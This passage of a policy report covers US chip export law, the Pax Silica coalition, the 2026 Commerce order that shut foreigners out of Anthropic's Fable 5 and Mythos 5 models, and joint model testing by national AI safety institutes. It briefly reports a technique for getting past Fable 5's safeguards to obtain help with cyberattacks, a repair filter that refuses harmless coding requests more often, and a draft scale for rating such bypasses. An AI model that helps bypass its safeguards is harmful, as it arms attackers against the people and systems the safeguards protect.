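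The comparison supports the Dutch warning that the MATCH Act could turn a dispute about China into one between allies, but it is less useful for predicting who would win. The Soviets mainly needed a limited number of turbines and compressors, and European companies could make most of the equipment themselves, whereas Chinese factories need parts and maintenance for as long as they run their machines. ASML also needs the EUV light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to ignore US law, Washington could stop those deliveries. It might hesitate, though, because this would also cut off the supply of machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips.

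The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. It covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not chip controls. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the statute, but ASML would then have to break either European or American law.

Reagan could end the pipeline sanctions on his own authority once the allies had agreed to a joint study of their trade with the Soviet bloc. Under the committee's text, a president facing the same resistance would have one 60-day extension. After that, Commerce would have to impose the controls even if a compromise were close, and could lift them only when the ally had adopted everything Congress asked for. In 1984 the Western allies agreed through negotiation on new joint limits on computer exports to the Soviet bloc.

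### The bill in December 2026

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed one of the last obstacles on 3 December by backing the chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, then suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Within hours of that report, the text of the defence bill came out on 8 December and included the MATCH Act.

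The MATCH Act is not yet law. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, although the House could vote as early as that week. Sjoerdsma interrupted a trade mission to the United Arab Emirates for meetings in Washington planned for 9 and 10 December, after the text had come out. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called the trip a last-minute effort to prevent the new restrictions.

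## Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

While Congress was working on a law to make allies match American controls, the State Department was asking many of the same governments to cooperate voluntarily. Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The coalition covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, ports and data centres. Helberg told the Financial Times that no other grouping was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact and its emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thought would lead countries to invest in duplicate industries.

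### From seven signatories to 25

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the summit. Digital Policy Alert also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as participants, but neither signed that day. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

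Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration in January 2026. India followed on 20 February, during its AI summit in New Delhi (Chronicle India's *India, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Ten more countries signed around the second summit, on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the same day. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

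Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. The two totals differ because this one includes Taiwan, which takes part as an observer and has not signed. TSMC makes most of the accelerators that the coalition wants to protect, but most members have no diplomatic relations with Taipei, and letting Taiwan sign would provoke Beijing. Observer status lets Taiwan attend without requiring members to settle its status. But Taiwan has made no commitments under the declaration, so Washington has to negotiate them with Taipei separately, as it did in the January 2026 trade deal.

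Bean notes that critics also find the choice of members inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are missing. Mexico's absence is odd for a supply-chain coalition, since Taiwanese manufacturers build many AI servers there.

### What the members promise

The December text, reproduced in full in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is a list of shared aims. Members "encourage efforts" to work together on models, chips, minerals and energy. They "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They intend to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

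The text comes closest to joint action in its plan to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against dumping and other non-market practices, but each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration has no budget, deadlines or voting procedure, and it does not require members to warn each other about new export rules. Australian Mining described it as non-binding.

Helberg convened a smaller group in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department said the declaration turned the coalition's principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline", as quoted in the Times of Oman article *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

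Under the baseline, the signatories agree to protect two categories of assets. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile buyer or thief a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

Suppose a Japanese company ships photoresist through Singapore to a chip factory in Israel. The photoresist is probably a sensitive technology, and Singapore's port and cargo-tracking system are critical infrastructure. All three governments have agreed to cooperate in protecting such technology and infrastructure. But none has to change a law, and Japan can still decide for itself whether the same photoresist may go to China. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that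 the declaration creates neither a common control list nor binding joint limits on exports to China.

The declaration's looseness has helped the coalition grow. A binding treaty would have needed ratification in many countries, and India and the Gulf states might not have accepted a shared control list. But a member can also ignore the declaration without breaking any legal obligation.

### The five working groups

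The signatories proposed five working groups to put the declaration into practice. The right-hand column gives examples of questions each group could take up, not an agreed agenda.

| Working group | A question it could take up |
|---|---|
| Policies that favour innovation | Does a member's AI law delay the release of new models? |
| Adoption of AI in key industries | How can hospitals and factories buy AI systems they can trust? |
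| Supply-chain cooperation | Where should members build a second source of gallium? |
| Safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs | Which ports and industrial zones should get faster customs clearance? |
| Security and resilience | How can members stop the diversion of accelerators? |

Export controls would fit best in the fifth group, but none of the five has the specific task of reviewing new controls before a government issues them.

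### Europe's objections

The EU joined in June despite strong French reservations. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France had called the initiative colonisation. Supporters argued that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips on its own and would have more influence inside the coalition than outside it. Critics thought signing would tie Europe to American technology and export controls. The December text does not require members to adopt those controls, so the critics' concern was what Washington might ask for later.

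The November declaration gave EU governments more reason to worry. Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact, and they objected to vague definitions and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). Some wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive technology or critical infrastructure. Without such criteria, American officials could describe almost any industrial product as sensitive and press Europeans to restrict it. European officials also remembered the AI Diffusion Rule, which had divided EU members into two groups.

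Another dispute concerned the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration wanted in the text. The EU's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence, and a second, undefined term could have caused legal confusion. The Commission asked for a note saying it understood the term to mean artificial intelligence, and the final text has a footnote saying this for "some participants", 观察者网 reported.

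EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, four days before the ceremony, and it did not obtain authority to sign in time. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, but it is unclear whether any of them did. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine other participants. This is weak evidence that the Europeans had not signed, since the article may have been describing only the ceremony.

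A Dutch signature would have had little legal effect, but the timing was awkward because the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act that same month.

### Announced money and money spent

The State Department announced on 26 March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Congress has to appropriate the money, and the department has to commit it to a recipient, before the recipient can be paid. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records that Congress had appropriated any of the $250 million.

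The sum is also small for the chip industry, at less than 1% of what Solidigm had planned to spend in New York. The fund could make more difference to mineral processing, where plants are cheaper, but a new plant also needs customers, and Chinese producers can cut their prices until it fails. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* therefore recommends guaranteed purchases, such as a 20-year contract for the US Defense Department to buy gallium from a Canadian or Australian plant. Such a contract would be enforceable in court, unlike anything in the two declarations.

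A second project, the Silicon Highway, is meant to speed up trusted shipments and catch suspicious ones, beginning in Panama. An approved exporter would register its cargo in a digital record, cryptographically protected so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Software would compare the record with manifests and customs declarations and estimate the risk of smuggling or false labelling. Low-risk cargo would move through quickly, and customs officers could concentrate on inspecting the rest. The National (2026) quoted Helberg as saying the platform would "reduce friction" in shipping technology.

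The State Department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August, a short window for a project worth up to $50 million. The public notice listed total estimated funding as $0, which may be a clerical error. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient by 17 November, though the department may have chosen one without publishing the award.

The platform could help with cases like the suspected false declarations in server purchases that Singapore has been investigating. It would not address remote access, because accelerators that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia or Japan can be imported with accurate paperwork. Members would also have to agree on who may see the shipping data and how a company can challenge a bad risk score. If American officials ran the system alone, they could learn a great deal about allied companies' customers.

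The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica. The request is in the explanatory statement to a spending bill, so it is not yet a legal requirement. A general strategy also might not show who received what.

### The Philippine hub

The coalition's most contested project is an industrial and data-centre hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The Philippine government has agreed to develop it on a site of roughly 16 square kilometres. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports official estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. At 150 litres per person a day, that would supply 600,000 people.

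More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and other activists say the hub would strain scarce water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. They demonstrated outside the US embassy in Manila in August, and the protests had grown to tens of thousands of people by the time of the San Francisco ceremony.

The water estimate is a maximum for a finished hub, and actual use would depend on what companies build and how they cool it. But the protesters are right to raise the issue before construction, when planners can still change the site or require recycled water. The project also creates a risk for Washington, because a later Philippine government could delay or cancel it if opposition keeps growing. Companies that had planned their supply chains around the hub would then have to look elsewhere. American cities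 have similar doubts about data centres. San Francisco temporarily stopped approving new ones in October, a month before Helberg's guests arrived.

The coalition's two best-known projects are in the Philippines and Panama. Neither country was among the ten signatories in November, so neither helped launch the working groups on security hubs and supply chains.

### China's response and the demand to choose

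Neither declaration names China, but Beijing sees both as directed against it. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 16 November that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

China has proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025 and presented it as a way to share AI's benefits widely, an attractive offer to governments with few chips and no frontier AI company.

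In August 2026 a leaked letter told Washington's partners that they could not take part in both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Some states have joined both. The December declaration has no such condition, so the letter imposed a new one on governments that had already signed. The declaration also has no procedure for expelling a member, so Washington would have to enforce the demand by other means, such as chip licences or investment.

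American officials have a legitimate concern about dual membership, since a working group on chip smuggling would be of little use if one participant passed its plans to Beijing. But the United States could keep governments with dual membership out of sensitive meetings and still cooperate with them on minerals or ports. If it forced them to choose, the coalition could lose members whose trade with China is too valuable to risk.

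### What the AI Opportunity Statement omits

Around the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They promised to support "pro-innovation regulation", encourage cross-border investment and widen access to computing power. They also agreed to explore joint exports of AI technology and to promote both open-weight and closed-weight models.

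The statement does not mention AI safety. It refers to "secure and trusted" AI but does not define either word, and has no commitments on testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents or delaying a release. It mentions testing only once, in support of companies' freedom to test and deploy their own systems.

According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The declaration's wording is softer, since no government promised to repeal or weaken a law. A country with demanding safety rules could sign and argue that those rules make people more willing to use AI. But American officials now have an agreed text to quote when they object to a partner's rules, and they can raise those objections in the San Francisco working group on innovation policy.

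Safety diplomacy has continued separately. On 10 November, five days before the San Francisco ceremony, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a shared responsibility for safe AI. Its supporters also acknowledged that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

### Do members get a say before Washington acts?

The footnote on "super intelligence" shows that partners can influence the coalition's documents, but they have had much less influence over American export rules. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, BIS announced its new licence requirements for chips going there, apparently after giving Singapore no more than advance notice. South Korea was a founding member, but its chipmakers still depend on annual American licences for their Chinese factories.

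Part of the difficulty is that the State Department runs Pax Silica, but BIS writes the export rules. A Singaporean official could have excellent contacts in Helberg's office and still be surprised by a new BIS rule. American diplomats can pass on a partner's concerns, but they cannot promise that BIS will delay a rule.

The coalition is less than a year old and can't fairly be expected to have changed how Washington makes export rules. There are also good reasons not to send every draft to 25 governments, some of which have companies that profit from selling to China. The working group on security and resilience would be a natural place to arrange confidential previews for the few governments most affected, provided that Commerce officials attended.

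For now, when Singapore asks BIS to treat its data-centre operators like American ones, it can cite the December promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access, but BIS is free to refuse.

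## The June 2026 order closing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including citizens of Pax Silica members, from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself or to its use over the internet.

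### Access before the order

Anthropic had been restricting access to its strongest models since April. Its Project Glasswing lets selected companies and agencies use them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers find them. About 50 organisations started with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, which includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan.

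On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, to the public worldwide, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

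### Friday, 12 June

The US government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to get help with cyberattacks. Its concern followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny such contacts when Congress questioned him in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

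Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday in Washington, almost midnight in Brussels and early Saturday in Tokyo. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models online.

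### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

A cloud service answers many customers' requests on the same machines. The account or access key sent with each request identifies the paying customer but not the citizenship of the person typing. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" excludes American citizens and lawful permanent residents, and includes companies incorporated abroad. The table applies that definition to invented users.

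| User of Fable 5 | Licence needed? | What Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese engineer in Ohio with a green card | No | An American internet address |
| Japanese colleague at the next desk on a temporary work visa | Yes | The same address and company account |
| American citizen working in Tokyo | Unclear, because the letter also covered sending the model abroad | A Japanese internet address |
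| Automated coding tool shared by an American company's staff | Yes, if any of the staff are foreign persons | The company's access key |

Shared tools made the problem especially hard. Companies had built Anthropic's models into sales platforms, coding environments and automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through any of these without logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic could in time have made its customers certify who their users were, but not in 90 minutes for a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

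The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

### A procedure with no place for allies

Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, so BIS did not have to publish a draft or invite comments. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The State Department, which would normally warn foreign governments, therefore had no formal part in the decision.

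American officials could still have notified allies such as Britain and Japan before Anthropic announced the shutdown, but there is no sign that they did. BIS had at least briefed the South Korean government before revoking the Korean factory permissions, and the Dutch government before the Affiliates Rule.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, along with a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review finds that rule a poor fit for a ban on all foreigners. It also doubts that an American company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and reads the answer, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing supports that doubt. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training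 another model on its answers. Rozenshtein considered the order at least legally plausible.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Even if its arguments are sound, the suit offers allies little reassurance, because a court case can last for months while the models stay offline.

### Reactions in allied capitals

European politicians saw the shutdown as proof of a dependence they had warned about. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, called it a "kill-switch", and a Dutch colleague, Bart Groothuis, said Europe needed its own models or would "face digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or trying out the model.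 The European Commission was more restrained, saying the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. On the first evening, allied representatives asked Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a scheme that would let "trusted partners" (countries or individual companies) use the most advanced American models (The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). They argued that better-equipped allies would be harder for China to attack. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen added that the two sides already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

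The summit produced no agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

### A partial return, then the lifting

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and all of them were American. The letter therefore restored access for a French engineer at a listed American power company, but not for a French power company.

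Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | More than 100 American organisations |
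| From 1 July | General public worldwide | The American organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

Foreign partners were still not on an equal footing after the legal controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that on 1 July the Commission was still hoping to obtain Mythos and was using a cybersecurity model from OpenAI in the meantime. The partners Anthropic had announced on 2 June were joining to use Mythos Preview, an older model that the order did not name, so those that had passed the security checks probably kept access to it throughout.

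In the 30 June letter, Lutnick also reserved Commerce's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

Other companies took the order as a warning. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

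### What allies did next

Several governments turned to building more of their own AI. At Evian, President Macron promised more money for French AI companies in case international cooperation failed, and warned that American firms could lose value if access to their models was switched on and off (Newsday). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it did not now "build out and diversify". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes plans by a British consortium, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European Commission package to expand computing power and support European AI tools.

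The order cannot have caused all of this, because projects of that size take months to prepare and European governments were already trying to reduce their reliance on American technology. The order did give supporters of such spending a concrete example. But a European model would still need accelerators designed by Nvidia, which the US government could also restrict.

An open-weight model is a cheaper safeguard. Anyone can download its weights, and no government can remotely switch off a copy that a hospital runs on its own servers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a software company, said that firms, including American ones, were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of such models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, which is a problem for Washington. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba. Ferren's *The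 U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* put China's leading models three to eight months behind the American frontier, which is close enough for many ordinary uses.

Some allies continued to ask for a guarantee. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards for controlling such technology "rather than having something that gets imposed". The issue came up again around NATO's July summit in Ankara, but only in informal discussions, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

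### The case for acting alone

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. He said that Amazon had demonstrated a serious flaw and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. If he is right, each day of talks with allies would have given anyone with an account another day to exploit the flaw. A draft sent to two dozen governments might also have leaked, and attackers could then have learned that the safeguards could be bypassed.

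Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It says that older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that Commerce's own testers at CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter calling for the restrictions to end. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine how serious the flaw was.

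Even a serious flaw would not explain why the order applied only to foreigners or why it covered Mythos 5. An American criminal could have exploited the flaw as easily as a foreign one. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Ferren mentions a possible reason, that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. That would have justified tighter checks on who was using Mythos 5, but hardly a ban on an EU agency.

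The direct harm to allied defenders was probably modest. Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and older models stayed online. But the order came just when Washington wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible before China had similar tools. Ferren points out that American bases in Japan rely on local power, water and communications, so a flaw that a Japanese utility misses can become a problem for the American military. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence in a shared crisis.

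The loss of trust will probably outlast the order. A Dutch bank choosing between an American model and a slightly weaker one it can run itself now has to consider that it could lose access to the American one on a Friday evening. The reversal after 18 days may reassure some buyers, but Commerce didn't explain what had made the models safe enough to restore or what would lead it to act again.

### Emergency notice and graded measures

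The easiest improvement would be for Commerce to telephone partner governments as it sends the letter. It could keep a list of their duty officers and tell them which models are affected and whom to contact about essential uses. This would need no new law. The officers would not have to know how the flaw works, and a leak would do little damage because a worldwide shutdown becomes public within hours. A call would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, but it could have given a hospital time to move its work to another model.

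More ambitiously, Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency that could investigate an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary order, and publish its reasons within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency could also take milder measures than a shutdown, such as requiring a repair and closer monitoring when a flaw is narrow. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the June flaw was narrow enough for those measures, and most users might never have noticed them.

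Three days would also be long enough to ask a few allied governments what they would lose, although Rasser does not give them a formal role in emergencies. But a dangerous flaw could stay open while the agency checks the claim. Staffing would also be difficult, because Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has about 30 employees and has received roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

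### Licence exceptions for allies

The letter of 26 June shows that Commerce can write exceptions quickly. The department could have listed ENISA or a Japanese grid operator alongside the American companies. Exempting organisations is also much more practical than sorting individuals by nationality, because Anthropic already knows its Glasswing partners and checks their security.

This would work less well for a public model like Fable 5, which has too many users to list. Commerce could exempt whole countries instead, but an exemption for France would not help Anthropic distinguish a French visitor in Ohio from a Chinese one. Exempting countries would also bring back the ranking of allies that caused so much resentment under the AI Diffusion Rule. For public models, repairing the safeguards for everyone is probably better than deciding which foreigners may have access.

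Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control category with technical thresholds, so that all developers know which models worry the government. Allied governments could then at least see in advance which of the models they use might be restricted, and propose exceptions before an emergency.

### Agreements on access

The EU's deal for Mythos 5 was with Anthropic, which could not bind the Commerce Department. A reliable guarantee has to come from the US government. The government might promise advance notice of any suspension, a deadline for reviewing it, and continued service for an agreed list of hospitals, utilities and security agencies. In return, Washington would reasonably want conditions such as checks on who uses the models and a ban on passing access to China.

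Commerce is unlikely to give up its emergency power entirely. Allies could more easily obtain a promise to keep listed defenders online unless they are themselves the security problem. European governments, Japan and South Korea have some leverage because American AI companies depend on their machines, chips and materials. In July, as the Commission prepared for a technology dialogue with Washington, its spokesperson ruled out one possible concession, saying that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation".

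### A US-led partnership with companies

Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition of governments and AI companies at a lunch with the G7 leaders on 17 June. The coalition would provide structured access to frontier models, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and cooperate on risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Carney agreed the United States could lead it.

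Companies would bring technical knowledge that most governments lack. Anthropic, for example, is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate ways around a model's safeguards. Each technique is rated by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Washington and its allies adopted such a scale, they could agree beforehand which ratings justify a repair and which justify a shutdown. With that agreement in place, Sacks and Anthropic would have been disputing a rating, and they might have been able to resolve it.

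But the companies would be helping to write rules for their own products. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable. The German Marshall Fund proposes starting with a smaller transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they turn into crises. The group would build on an existing US–EU commitment to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules.

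Neither forum could stop another letter unless the United States agreed to use the forum before sending one. So far the administration has moved towards earlier American control. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

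## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, belong to a network of ten government testing bodies. Members have tested models together three times, mainly to find out whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same model.

### Members and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement on AI safety science that governments issued at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six months later, testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched the network in San Francisco. Its mission statement describes the members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network has no power over AI companies or its members' laws.

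Japan helped lead the second exercise and supplied one of its datasets. South Korea's institute ran its own variations in the third, and members met in Seoul in July 2026. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU. Taiwan's digital ministry has had an AI evaluation centre since 2023, but Taiwan is not a member, probably for diplomatic reasons, as with Pax Silica.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the omission of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year. Officials presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.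 The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The work itself changed less, because the joint exercises had concentrated on methods from the start.

Britain coordinates the network in 2026, and the network's members have mostly been writing guidance. They completed their first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs and making results comparable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

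| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; two cybersecurity benchmarks, on Mistral Large only | Singapore and Britain, with some repeat tests by Japan and Australia |
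| July 2025 | Four unnamed models acting as agents | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 cybersecurity tasks | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples first and asked it to reason step by step. The scores they recorded still differed by more than five percentage points.

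| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before corrections | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to two technical choices. One was the limit on answer length. If the limit cuts the model off before it finishes its working, the scoring program finds no answer and marks the problem wrong. The other was how the program picked the final answer out of the text. A program that looks for "1200", for example, may reject "$1,200".

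The reading scores differed for another reason. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Treaty of Rome" and the model replies "Treaty of Rome in 1957". Three of its five words match, so precision is 0.6. Recall is 1, and F1 is 0.75. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible could raise the score to 1 without improving the model's reading. The American team had spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first, while the other two teams used basic instructions.

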